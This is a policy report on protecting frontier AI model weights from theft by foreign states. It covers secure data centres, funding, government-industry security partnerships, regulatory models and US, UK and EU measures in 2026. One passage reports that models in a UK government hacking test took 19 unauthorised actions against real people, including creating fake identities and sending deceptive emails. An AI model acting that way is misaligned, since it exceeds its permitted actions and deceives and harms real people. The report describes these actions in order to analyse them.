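Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. It could remove whole classes of software flaws, but it has been very slow. IFP says the proof for seL4, the small core of an operating system, took five years, while Nevo says a leading AI company may have billions of lines of code. IFP hopes AI will make such proofs practical at scale. For staff screening, Nevo cites the rules for American nuclear plants as a precedent.

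Companies cannot buy the kind of test that the quarterly attacks would provide. They already hire outsiders to break into their systems, but as Ladish observes, a hired tester cannot legally plant a spy on the staff or tamper with an outside supplier's software. Nevo's teams would use unpublished software flaws, physical break-ins and deception, and would test what a disloyal employee could do with valid credentials. Companies would have to repair serious weaknesses quickly. The attacks would also produce the first good evidence on the 10 points in the example above, by showing how often a defence holds against a state's own attackers.

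The buildings would come in three stages:

1. The Defense and Energy departments, together with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government centre that tests AI models, would study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible. They would look at existing sites that they could convert, and at the legal powers they would need.
2. One of the two departments would back small pilot sites that run finished models but do not do pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The sites would test equipment, train staff and handle sensitive government work.
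3. Government and industry would build full-size SL5 data centres together, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

The government would own the large sites, and public-private partnerships would operate them, much as contractors run the Energy Department's national laboratories. Companies could keep developing their own models there, so this arrangement stops short of a national project in which the government leads the research.

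In an emergency, the pilot sites could also house a model whose importance became clear only after training. But if a spy service had already copied the weights from an ordinary data centre, moving the model would not bring the copy back. It would also not remove a trigger planted during training. Only the later, full-size sites would protect a model from the start.

In its own, more modest plan for a secure site, IFP asked the Defense Department to build and operate one pilot cluster at SL4. IFP said no AI training data centre had reached that level, but thought it achievable within a few years with targeted investment.

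### Building tools before requiring them

Nevo's aim is "optionality", which means having the tools ready so that the country can raise security quickly if it needs to. Nevo does not ask companies to adopt them all now. If the work takes three years and the government starts only once a model has become vital to national security, that model will be exposed for three years. If the government starts earlier, it can require companies to use the finished tools, pay them to do so, or leave the choice to them. It can also use the tools itself on models it has received from companies. Nevo argues that because nobody has to use the tools, creating them does not in itself slow AI development.

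This lets people who disagree about how dangerous AI will become support the same programme. It also puts off the hardest decision, which is when the danger justifies security measures that slow a company's work. Cheaper and better hardware would lower the price of SL5, but an isolated network, a cap on outgoing data and a two-person rule would slow work in 2029 about as much as they would today, so companies would still have the same reasons to resist them.

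Unused tools may also become outdated, because a protective enclosure designed for one generation of chips may not suit the next. Engineers also learn a lot about a security system only when people try to do real work inside it. The pilot sites would help because they would run real work for government customers.

### Paying with land and permits

A government can also offer companies permission to build, which they cannot easily buy. IFP proposed "special compute zones", regions where developers could quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. This would be valuable to developers, according to Fist's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, because a new American power line takes ten years on average, more than 70 per cent of the energy projects waiting to connect to the grid eventually withdraw, and the largest maker of gas turbines has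 reportedly sold out beyond 2030.

In a zone, the government would open federal land and use national security exemptions to shorten environmental reviews. It would use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to prioritise orders for turbines and transformers and to lend money for new power plants. In exchange, companies would accept security requirements. A company that agreed would get electricity sooner than a rival that refused, so good security would no longer put it behind its rivals.

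IFP wants to start from existing standards for defence contractors and government cloud services. It concedes that these would not stop the most sophisticated attackers, so officials would also help companies directly with design, staff screening and test attacks. Fist would add physical protection for shipments to the data centres.

The zones would cost taxpayers much less than Nevo's large sites, because companies would build and own the data centres. The government would bear the risk on its loans and would have to override some environmental and local objections. It would also have less control, because it could not refuse to open an unsafe data centre as an owner could. If an official found a weakness in a finished data centre, they would have to threaten penalties against a company that the government had just spent years helping.

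The government can trade faster permits for better security only while permits are hard to get. President Biden's order on AI infrastructure made federal land available and set some security requirements, which Fist considers too weak. In December 2026 Congress sent the president a wider reform that would speed up permits for power plants, transmission lines and data centres. According to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026), large technology users will have to help pay for grid upgrades, a condition that protects household electricity bills. Once every developer can get permits faster, the government has less to offer in return for security, though it can still offer land, loans and places in the queue for turbines.

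### What Washington has funded

Both plans depend on the US government, which by December 2026 had started on some of the cheaper parts. The defence act for 2026 directs the NSA to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by states (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). It also orders the Defense Department to write security standards for the AI it buys. Those standards will cover model weights and training methods and will become a condition of defence contracts, according to *CMMC For AI?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Contractors may recover some of the cost of meeting them through their prices, so the standards could become an indirect form of public funding, though only for companies that want defence contracts.

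Government staff are also working on standards for everyone else. Guo and Tomlinson's draft responds to a request in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to the law firm's note *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). NIST (2026) brought together the SL5 Task Force's proposals, a RAND standard for SL3 and CAISI's own framework at a July workshop. The salaries and meetings cost very little compared with a data centre, but the later stages need a standard to build to.

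The administration has also ordered secure capacity for its own use. A presidential memo in June 2026 directed national security agencies to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Carahsoft, which sells technology to the government, says the memo also calls for secure computing and classified AI enclaves. Agencies could learn much of what they would learn from Nevo's pilot sites by running these facilities. The facilities would protect the copies of models that agencies use, but not the originals, which would stay with the companies.

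Much larger sums go to the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. Other agencies have joined with commitments of more than $5 billion. Most of the known projects have little to do with guarding models. MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* describes research on rare earths, fusion and particle accelerators, with $293 million available in the first round and $60 million for the largest project, on nuclear energy. The Defense Department plans to contribute more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, but in FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026), the official responsible singled out quantum computing and digital twins, which are detailed simulations of real equipment. FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*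 does note a security element, a requirement that the energy secretary prepare a plan to protect the programme's own datasets.

Even Genesis has had trouble getting money from Congress. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's new AI and quantum office, mainly for supercomputers, and both chambers refused. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. In late November the programme was still running on the previous year's budget, under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December.

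The National Science Foundation, one of Nevo's intended funders, may shrink. The administration's 2027 budget request would cut its funding from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion (Liu, 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*), though Congress does not have to agree.

The next defence bill was also unfinished. The House passed its version in July, with a programme for reporting AI incidents inside the Defense Department, but Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's version, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still arguing at the start of December over whether to add tighter chip export controls.

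None of this funding pays for the SL5 sites that Nevo describes. Intelligence budgets are secret and may include some relevant spending, but an effort costing tens of billions of dollars and involving most of the leading companies would be hard to hide.

### Is money the constraint?

Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, the Associated Press reported. That would cover the hypothetical $5 billion programme sixteen times over. The company would still lose money on the programme, because it would spend $5 billion to avoid an expected loss of $2 billion. The externality argument therefore still holds, but it is hard for the largest companies to claim that they can't afford the programme.

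A company also has more to lose from theft as its value grows. If a theft would cost it more than $50 billion, the hypothetical programme would pay for itself and the company should buy it without help. Whether a real theft would cost that much depends on what the thief does. A state that offered a cheap copy around the world could take many of the company's customers. A state that quietly used the copy for spying might cost the company almost nothing while doing great harm to its home country, so companies may have the least reason to prevent the thefts that worry governments most.

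The cost of SL5 is uncertain. Ladish guessed that it would take about a third of an AI company's budget and warned that the figure was rough. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a think-tank report, calls for at least $2 billion in extra cyber and physical defences for American AI data centres by 2030. Its only support for that figure is a property adviser's guide to construction costs. The report is mostly about keeping the centres running through attacks and power cuts, and says little about the cost of keeping a top spy service away from the weights.

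Time may be a tighter limit than money. Ladish cites RAND's estimate that some of the necessary research could take as long as five years, and money raised in 2026 cannot buy an accelerator that nobody has designed yet. Meanwhile, companies are building data centres at record speed. IAPS warns that security is simpler and cheaper to build in at the start than to add later, so each year of delay leaves more data centres to convert or abandon.

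Early spending can shorten the wait, and this is the strongest case for public funding. A company that paid for a tamper-proof chip enclosure would bear the whole cost, and its rivals could soon buy the same enclosure from the supplier, so each company has a reason to let another go first. IAPS says that important defences against states remain underfunded. It suggests that DARPA hire two programme managers for AI hardware and for physical supply chains, which would cost very little compared with a data centre.

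For measures that companies could adopt immediately, such as stricter internal access or a second person's approval, a legal requirement on all the leading developers looks better than a grant. It would cost taxpayers little, and no company would fall behind the others by complying. But a legal requirement cannot produce a chip that does not exist or give a company the NSA's knowledge of foreign spies.

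### Rich companies and slow governments

Taxpayers could fairly ask why they should help some of the world's richest companies guard their own property. In the example, $2 billion of the benefit goes to the company, so a government that paid the full $5 billion would pay $2 billion more than it needed to. The government would struggle to avoid overpaying because the company knows far better than any official what a theft would cost it. A company that hopes for a grant also has a reason to understate that cost or to postpone work it would otherwise have done.

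The proposals limit the gift to companies to some extent. Under Nevo's plan, the government would own the expensive sites and could charge rent. Published research would help small companies as well as large ones. Fist relies on loans and conditions, citing the CHIPS Act, which subsidised American chip factories, as a precedent. IFP suggests prizes for better chip enclosures, with industry sharing the cost, so that the government would pay only for designs that work. A more basic argument for public funding is that the public would bear most of the loss from a theft, so refusing to pay on principle would mainly hurt the public if companies then stayed at SL3. But this argument holds only if lawmakers will not make the companies pay. The companies are so rich that lawmakers should probably try that first wherever the technology already exists.

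Speed is a more serious problem for Nevo's large sites. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, reports that members of Congress worry the Pentagon has not used the flexible buying powers they gave it. The Senate's bill restricts some officials' travel until they meet set goals. Ladish adds that the government struggles to match top engineers' pay, and that most of the best defenders work for technology companies. This is a reason to operate the sites jointly, as Nevo plans, rather than have the government run them alone.

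Governments can award research money faster. The Energy Department announced the first round of Genesis grants in March 2026 and named the 278 winners in July. IAPS recommends funding tools that avoid ordinary procurement, including prizes, small-business grants and "other transactions", a flexible type of contract. Nevo notes that each part of the sprint would be useful on its own, so officials could start on vetting, testing and research before deciding on the buildings.

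Even if Congress paid for the whole sprint in 2027 and it took the planned two to three years, the tools would not be ready until 2029 or 2030, which would at best barely meet the SL5 Task Force's target. The full-size data centres would come later still, because under Nevo's plan, construction would start only after the pilots had succeeded.

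## How far can security partnerships between governments and companies go?

Governments can help AI companies with security without building data centres. In a partnership, the companies keep running their own systems while the state contributes things only a state has, or sets rules for the companies to follow. American agencies have worked this way with power stations, chemical plants and defence contractors for decades. How well this would work against foreign spies depends on what the state offers and whether companies can refuse it.

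### What only a state can supply

A company's security team can study attacks on its own network but can't read a foreign intelligence service's messages, as an agency such as the NSA sometimes can. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study drawing on 17 interviews, sorts the information governments could share into three kinds. Strategic information covers which states want a company's models and how badly. Operational information describes the methods of a particular campaign. Tactical information includes details such as the internet addresses an intruder is using this week.

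One interviewee from industry complained that agencies share too much tactical data, which companies can often find on their own, and too little that would help executives decide how much to spend on security. Strategic warnings are probably the most useful to an AI company, since the danger it faces depends heavily on a foreign government's intentions.

Agencies hesitate to share what they know because a warning can reveal how they learned it. Mitch and colleagues describe one way round this:

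1. An intelligence agency learns of a phishing campaign against AI companies and writes a "tearline", a version of its report that leaves out the source.
2. A single lead agency passes the tearline to the companies' security teams.
3. The teams search their systems and report back, even if they find nothing.
4. The lead agency removes the companies' names and returns the results to the intelligence agencies.
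5. Companies that found traces of the campaign receive further details.

The government could also give some company staff security clearances. Cleared staff could read much more, but only in a secure facility (a SCIF), and they couldn't tell most of their colleagues what they had read. Google already handles classified material, while newer AI companies may lack the rooms and procedures to do so. More information doesn't always help. In a 2019 survey that Mitch and colleagues cite, at most 18 per cent of security staff named a government programme as their main source of information about threats.

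The study sets out three options for vetting staff. A full clearance investigation is the most thorough, and the government keeps checking criminal, financial and terrorism records afterwards. But only American citizens qualify, and AI companies rely heavily on researchers born abroad. A background investigation without a clearance could cover foreign citizens and leave the hiring decision to the company, though the agency responsible would need new legal powers. The cheapest option is for a company to submit a list of names and an agency to answer pass or fail. Chemical plants once had to screen staff in a similar way, and the checks identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access. Such a check would miss a spy with a clean record, because it can only catch people the state already suspects.

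Government red teams, which attack a system to test it, can work for longer and with better information than commercial ones. CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, spent eight months attacking another federal agency as a foreign state would, while commercial tests typically last two or three months. Eight months is still short compared with an OC5 operation, which can run for years. Pentagon teams also use classified reports on how countries such as China and Russia operate.

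These teams are scarce. Mitch and colleagues report chronic staff shortages at the Pentagon and cuts to CISA's red team in early 2025. Companies may also refuse to let them in, for fear of exposing trade secrets or inviting regulation. The study suggests starting with "purple team" exercises, in which attackers and defenders work together openly. Companies would find these easier to accept, but an exercise that the defenders know about can't show whether they would notice a real intruder.

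Governments also hold anti-tamper technology, which hides or destroys a device's secrets when someone opens it. Armed forces use it to stop an enemy from copying captured weapons. Companies can't buy the restricted versions, so Nevo wants agencies to license or release them. Mitch and colleagues make the more modest proposal of joint trials of larger hardware security modules, which are sealed, tamper-resistant devices that engineers have not yet scaled up to frontier models. An agency that needs secure computing for its own work could build the first larger modules and let companies learn from the results.

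### Lessons from other industries

Mitch and colleagues also studied how American industries adopted common security rules. They count seven sets of rules, although their list has eight entries.

| What the rules protect | Who runs them | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants | Government | Officials left cybersecurity guidance unrevised for more than a decade, and the legal authority expired in 2023 |
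| Electricity grid | Industry body with federal backing | Some companies ignored voluntary rules until a 2005 law allowed penalties |
| Nuclear power stations | Government | An operator that breaks the rules can lose its licence |
| Classified information held by contractors | Government | Deliberate mishandling can lead to prison, but firms can avoid the rules by declining the work |
| Other sensitive defence data | Government | Contractors vouched for themselves until audits in 2019 found basic protections missing |
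| Cloud services for federal agencies | Government | Approvals took so long that some agencies used uncertified services |
| Health records | Government | The number of investigators fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023 while breaches rose |
| Payment cards | Industry | Some scanning tools missed known flaws, so insecure firms received certificates |

The study finds that rules need four things to succeed: a body with enough authority, staff and expertise to lead; clear security requirements; independent checks; and penalties or rewards that make companies comply. Most of the failures in the table happened because one of these was missing. The grid body could not punish anyone for breaking its requirements, and nobody checked whether the defence contractors met theirs.

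Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so inspectors could get to know each of them well. The rules on health records, by contrast, cover more than a million organisations, far too many to inspect.

Writing the requirements would be harder. A regulator can prescribe measures, such as a type of encryption, which makes inspection simple but encourages companies to satisfy the rule rather than improve their security. Existing standards also have gaps. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from RAND's levels SL2 to SL4 with five existing standards and found several that no standard covered in detail, including limits on the rate at which data can leave. NIST has since begun work on guidance for AI data centres. A regulator can instead set an outcome, such as preventing a foreign state from copying the weights, and let each company choose its methods. This suits a fast-moving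 field, but an inspector can't easily tell whether a company has achieved the outcome, because a successful theft may leave no trace. The regulator would have to rely heavily on red teams.

### RAND's four models for AI

From these cases, the study develops four ways to govern the security of AI companies and rates each of them.

| Model | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
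|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate for developers of high-risk models | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for companies whose models federal agencies use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Voluntary collaboration with government | Low | Low | Light |

CAISI now tests models by agreement with the companies. Under the legal mandate, Congress would make it a regulator. Developers would have to register their models, submit security plans, and report any serious incident within 72 hours. Officials would inspect their sites, and NSA or CISA teams would test their systems by attacking them. A company that failed would get a deadline to fix the problem, perhaps 30 days for a critical fault. If it missed the deadline, the regulator could fine it, name it publicly or halt its training runs.

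Under the authorisation model, the government would use its power as a customer. An accredited outside assessor would check each company, and approval would last about two years. According to Mitch and colleagues, companies can currently sell models to agencies through approved cloud services without applying the same controls to the systems where they develop those models. Authorisation would close this gap. Under industry certification, companies would write the standards themselves, pay outside auditors and publish the results. A company that broke the rules could lose its certificate.

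Voluntary collaboration gets the lowest rating for security because it helps only in particular areas, and only the companies that choose to take part. The tearlines, vetting and red teams would all be available under this model and could still help, but nobody could make a company fix what a red team found. The legal mandate also includes government red-teaming, and adds the power to require fixes.

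The ratings are the researchers' judgement. They had too little public data to establish which existing regime had produced the best security, and they spoke to relatively few current employees of AI companies.

Even the mandate would not require enough security to stop a top state attacker. Its strictest requirements would generally aim for SL3 and SL4. Only the authorisation model requires SL5, and only for companies whose models handle secret and top secret data, so a company could avoid the requirement by turning down that work.

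The fines might also be too small. The study's example for a critical violation starts at $10 million and adds $5 million a day, with a cap of perhaps 2 per cent of annual revenue. With that cap, a company with revenue of $50 billion would owe at most $1 billion. The hypothetical security programme discussed earlier left its company $3 billion worse off, so that company would save money by paying the fine instead of running the programme. The power to halt training would probably deter a company in a race much more.

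Another weakness is that the mandate would sort models by the number of calculations used in training. In the study's example, the top tier starts at 10²⁶ calculations, and only that tier has to plan for state attackers. If the computing power needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, a developer could match a 10²⁶ model two years later with an eighth of the calculations. The newer model would fall into the middle tier, although it would be just as useful to a thief. The regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would bring in more companies, including smaller ones.

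### What Washington has adopted

American policy in 2026 is mostly voluntary for companies, and much of it concerns what models might do rather than the risk of theft.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it does about theft by states |
|---|---|---|
| Defence act for 2026 | Agencies, and defence contractors once the standards are ready | Orders NSA guidance and security standards for contracts |
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | Agencies; companies may choose to take part | States a general policy against theft and protects models while the government has access to them |
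| National security memorandum, 5 June | Agencies | Directs them to guard frontier models and data centres |
| Framework for reviewing models, August | Nobody; companies may choose to take part | Restricts access to a model during its review |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Nobody; six companies signed it | Nothing specific |

The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) deals mainly with models that are good at hacking. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of these skills. The director of the NSA then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days and that the order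 gives no criteria for choosing the partners.

The order gave the NSA more influence relative to CAISI, the other agency that works most closely with AI companies. CAISI had been testing models for dangerous abilities by agreement with the developers. The NSA's AI Security Center, set up in 2023, offers threat intelligence and test attacks, mainly to defence contractors. The NSA now also decides which models deserve special treatment. This could improve security, because the agency that knows most about foreign hackers will see the best models early. But the order doesn't require the NSA to offer test attacks to the companies that built those models.

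Officials presented the resulting framework to leading companies in August and decided not to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of its terms, based on reports and a source familiar with the meeting. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security, but apparently defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk". During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment that logs all access, and employees can make only limited use of it. Nolan takes this limit to include the developer's own staff.

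These are real protections against theft, but they last at most 30 days. The government also asked companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. A spy could therefore steal a checkpoint before the review began, or copy the finished weights from an ordinary data centre after it ended.

The national security memorandum deals with theft more directly, but its main aim is to make security agencies adopt AI faster, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Because it is addressed to agencies, it can't require a private company to rebuild its network. Under it, agencies can offer companies intelligence and advice, or attach conditions to their contracts.

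The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has more specific commitments. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general.) According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. After a meeting in early December, the White House announced deadlines, listed in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees aim to hold their first reviews by the same date.

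The longest published extracts from the Accord, in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, concern how models behave. The Accord mentions cybersecurity, but as a risk from models, alongside biological and chemical weapons. An auditor could therefore find every control working even if a foreign intelligence service had already copied the company's weights. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it carries no penalties, puts no agency in charge and leaves open what the auditors must test, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes. On RAND's scale, it combines voluntary collaboration with the outside audits of industry certification, but without a certificate that could be withdrawn from a company.

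The auditors could still provide independent checks on weight security within months, without waiting for a law, if the companies and the government added it to the January standards. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the administration has also formed a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which is due to report around the start of February, 120 days after the president announced it on 4 October.

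Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) want the president to go much further. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, they argue that Washington must treat the security of frontier AI companies as its own responsibility instead of leaving it to the companies' business judgement. A president who accepted this argument would consider a theft's harm to the whole country, not only to the company.

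A president can do a good deal without Congress. RAND's authorisation model needs only guidance from the White House budget office and a change to the purchasing rules. But the next president can undo such measures. The June memorandum itself revoked some of the restrictions President Biden had placed on security agencies.

A law would last longer, and Congress has several proposals. Nolan reports that the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, describes another bill, the American AI Security Act, introduced in September, which would impose mandatory requirements. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes hazard levels like those for nuclear sites, with independent examiners working inside the companies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction,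 cyberattacks and loss of control. They would not cover theft, but lawmakers could easily require stronger protection for the weights at each higher level.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain relies mostly on voluntary cooperation. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models before and after release, and a government code of practice from January 2025 recommends basic security measures for AI systems. Neither is designed to stop a top spy service from stealing weights.

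Government testing can also create risks. Nolan reports that during the institute's hacking tests in July 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards. It is now building new network controls. A government that wants access to frontier models, or to their weights, has to defend its test systems to the same standard as the companies defend theirs.

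The European Union comes closer to RAND's legal mandate. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't. This duty covers theft, but the law doesn't specify which class of attacker "adequate" security must withstand. Under a voluntary code of practice, companies state which attackers they defend against, including insiders and non-state outsiders. A company could satisfy much of this at about SL3.

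The EU also has less to offer in return. Intelligence agencies belong to its member countries, and most of the companies that need protecting are American. So the EU can demand good security, but it can't send a team like the NSA's to test it.

### The June export controls

On 12 June 2026, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, by sending the company a letter saying it needed export licences for them. According to Mills, researchers had found ways round the models' safeguards, and the United States had never before applied export controls directly to model weights. The models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*), so the export rule cut off American customers too.

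The executive order had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, but that clause applied only to the order's section on frontier models and did not affect the Commerce Department's existing powers. Companies now know that a government that invites them to cooperate can also take their best products off the market within days. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the outcome a de facto licensing system.

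The Commerce Department could in principle use the same power to improve security against spies, by making good protection for the weights a condition of an export licence. The threat of losing the world market would influence a company far more than RAND's example fines. But the department would need a public standard to judge companies by and inspectors to check them.

The way the power was used in June did nothing to prevent theft. Taking a model out of service stops customers from misusing it, but the weights stay on the company's computers, where a spy can still reach them. If a foreign state had already copied them, it could have kept using the model during the 18 days when American companies could not. Rasser's call for an "off-ramp", a response between inaction and a shutdown, applies to security failures as well. RAND's sequence of repair deadlines, fines and then a halt to training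 is one example.

### The December cryptography disclosure

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. The companies did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods, but said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. According to Reuters, officials and companies had met two days earlier and repeated the government's view that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

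The private warning gave defenders a head start. On 2 December, before the companies' announcement, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the newer standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery from the Americans and confirmed that it was valid and that it involved algorithms now in use, according to The Record. No law required the companies to tell the government first. If they had published immediately, spy services and criminal groups would have had the same information as the people trying to fix the problem.

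Nobody outside this small group can check whether the threat is as limited as the companies and officials say. The NSA's two jobs, protecting American networks and breaking other countries' codes, can also conflict. It could use an unpublished weakness for either, so a bank in Europe or Asia has to trust that the agency put defence first.

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Because cooperation was voluntary, the companies could decide whether to comply. In their statement, they said they had restricted access to the findings, but they did not announce a pause.

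The discoveries also gave foreign intelligence services a strong new reason to break in. Like other small secrets, a mathematical attack could be stolen despite a limit on outgoing data. The government could have offered the two companies emergency help with vetting, test attacks and secure rooms, but neither the government nor the companies have announced any such help.

### Objections and replies

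Companies can ignore today's partnerships, which is the most obvious complaint about them, and the American record supports it. Defence contractors who certified their own security lacked basic measures such as a second login step, and some electricity companies disregarded voluntary rules for years. But the grid's history also supports starting with voluntary rules. The industry body wrote them first and later asked Congress for the power to enforce them, so the law had tested standards to build on. The signatories of the Accord likewise accept that it may make sense to turn its steps into law. Starting with voluntary rules works only if the law takes effect before attackers steal the models, and the grid's enforcement powers came in 2005, about four decades after the great blackout of 1965.

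Binding rules could hurt small firms. Mitch and colleagues report that many companies with fewer than 50 employees see the cost of security rules for defence work as a barrier to entering the market. The usual remedy is to match the rules to the risk, so that a start-up with a weak model faces only light requirements. This works for most small firms, since a top spy service has little reason to spend $1 billion on stealing a model that it could match at home. But a small company that builds a frontier model would be an ideal target, with a valuable model and weak security, and exempting it would defeat the purpose of the rules. It would be better to give such companies subsidised access to secure data centres and government red teams.

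The August framework appears to leave out developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and some of them fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. Rules against theft do little for these companies once they release the weights, because attackers no longer need to steal them. Before release, the companies still need to protect their training methods and keep attackers from poisoning their training data.

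Critics also fear regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. According to Nolan's source, only a handful of companies were present when officials explained the August framework. A large company might welcome expensive rules that its smaller rivals can't afford. The government still needs the companies' help, because few officials know how a frontier training cluster works, and RAND thinks rules written with industry are more likely to be practical. Independent auditors and a public comment period would limit the companies' influence. The nuclear regulator, for example, works closely with its industry but publishes proposed rules for comment and announces its penalties.

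In *Locked Down*, Leicht worries more about the government's role in a partnership. He expects governments to take control of frontier AI because the security risks are real, but warns that blindly trusting this process would hand the technology to intelligence agencies or unpredictable political appointees. He wants security measures that distribute some of the power. A partnership can do this better than a national project, provided that the agency setting the rules does not also gather the intelligence and test the defences. In the current American arrangement, the NSA's director decides which models are covered, and the NSA is also one of the main sources of intelligence and test attacks.

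The secrecy of the August framework makes all these problems harder to judge. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued in a post that Nolan quotes that a rulebook known only to tech companies doesn't work. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) adds that Congress needs the framework to write its own rules. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that members of Congress have attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework.

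Officials have some reason for secrecy. If they published a test of models' hacking skills, developers could train their models to pass it, and a detailed account of a company's defences would help a spy plan an attack. But neither reason justifies hiding which companies the rules cover, what level of attacker those companies must be able to stop, or what happens to those that fail. RAND's proposed regulator would publish an annual report on common weaknesses without naming the companies that had them. If all this were public, a small developer could work out what defences it had to build, and Congress could see whether the rules dealt with theft at all.

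## How well have governments kept their own secrets from other states?

Proposals for a larger government role in AI security usually assume that governments are better than companies at keeping secrets from foreign spies. Nevo's state-owned data centres, the NSA's test attacks and official staff vetting all depend on this. Governments have spent decades guarding bomb designs, stealth aircraft and hacking tools from each other, so we can test the assumption against their record. The best-known failures are mostly American, perhaps because the United States investigates its failures more publicly than most countries do.

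| Case | What the attackers obtained | Main way in | Where the secret was kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1940s | Bomb designs and a method of enriching uranium | Staff who spied for the Soviet Union | Guarded laboratories |
| URENCO, 1974–75 | Centrifuge designs and suppliers' names | A subcontractor's employee | A shared plant and a contractor's offices |
| F-35 fighter, from about 2007 | Data on design and electronics | Contractors' computers | Connected company networks |
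| US personnel records, 2014–15 | Files on 21.5 million people | A contractor's login | A connected office network |
| NSA hacking tools, by 2016 | Working attack software | Unknown | Unknown |
| CIA hacking tools, 2016 | At least 180 gigabytes of data | An employee | A separate internal network |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Email and files from federal agencies | A supplier's software updates | Connected office networks |
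| US telecoms, found in 2024 | Call records, some calls, wiretap data | Weakly protected network equipment | Private companies' networks |

### Office networks and their suppliers

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) kept the questionnaires that people fill in to get a security clearance. The forms cover debts, relatives abroad and past drug use, which a spy service could use to find people to recruit or blackmail. Hackers, probably based in China, copied the records of 21.5 million people and 5.6 million sets of fingerprints from OPM, according to SecurityWeek. An AI company that followed the SL5 draft would collect similar answers from its staff and would have to guard them too.

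The House Oversight Committee's staff report *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) concluded that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) could have prevented the theft. The agency's inspector general had warned since at least 2005 that its systems were highly vulnerable. Krebs on Security (2016) lists outdated technology and blunders by senior managers among the causes. The Intercept's *OPM Spent Less Than Nearly All Other Federal Agencies on Cybersecurity* (2016) charts how little the agency had invested in protection. Republicans wrote the committee's report and had a reason to be harsh on a Democratic administration, but the warnings had begun under a Republican president.

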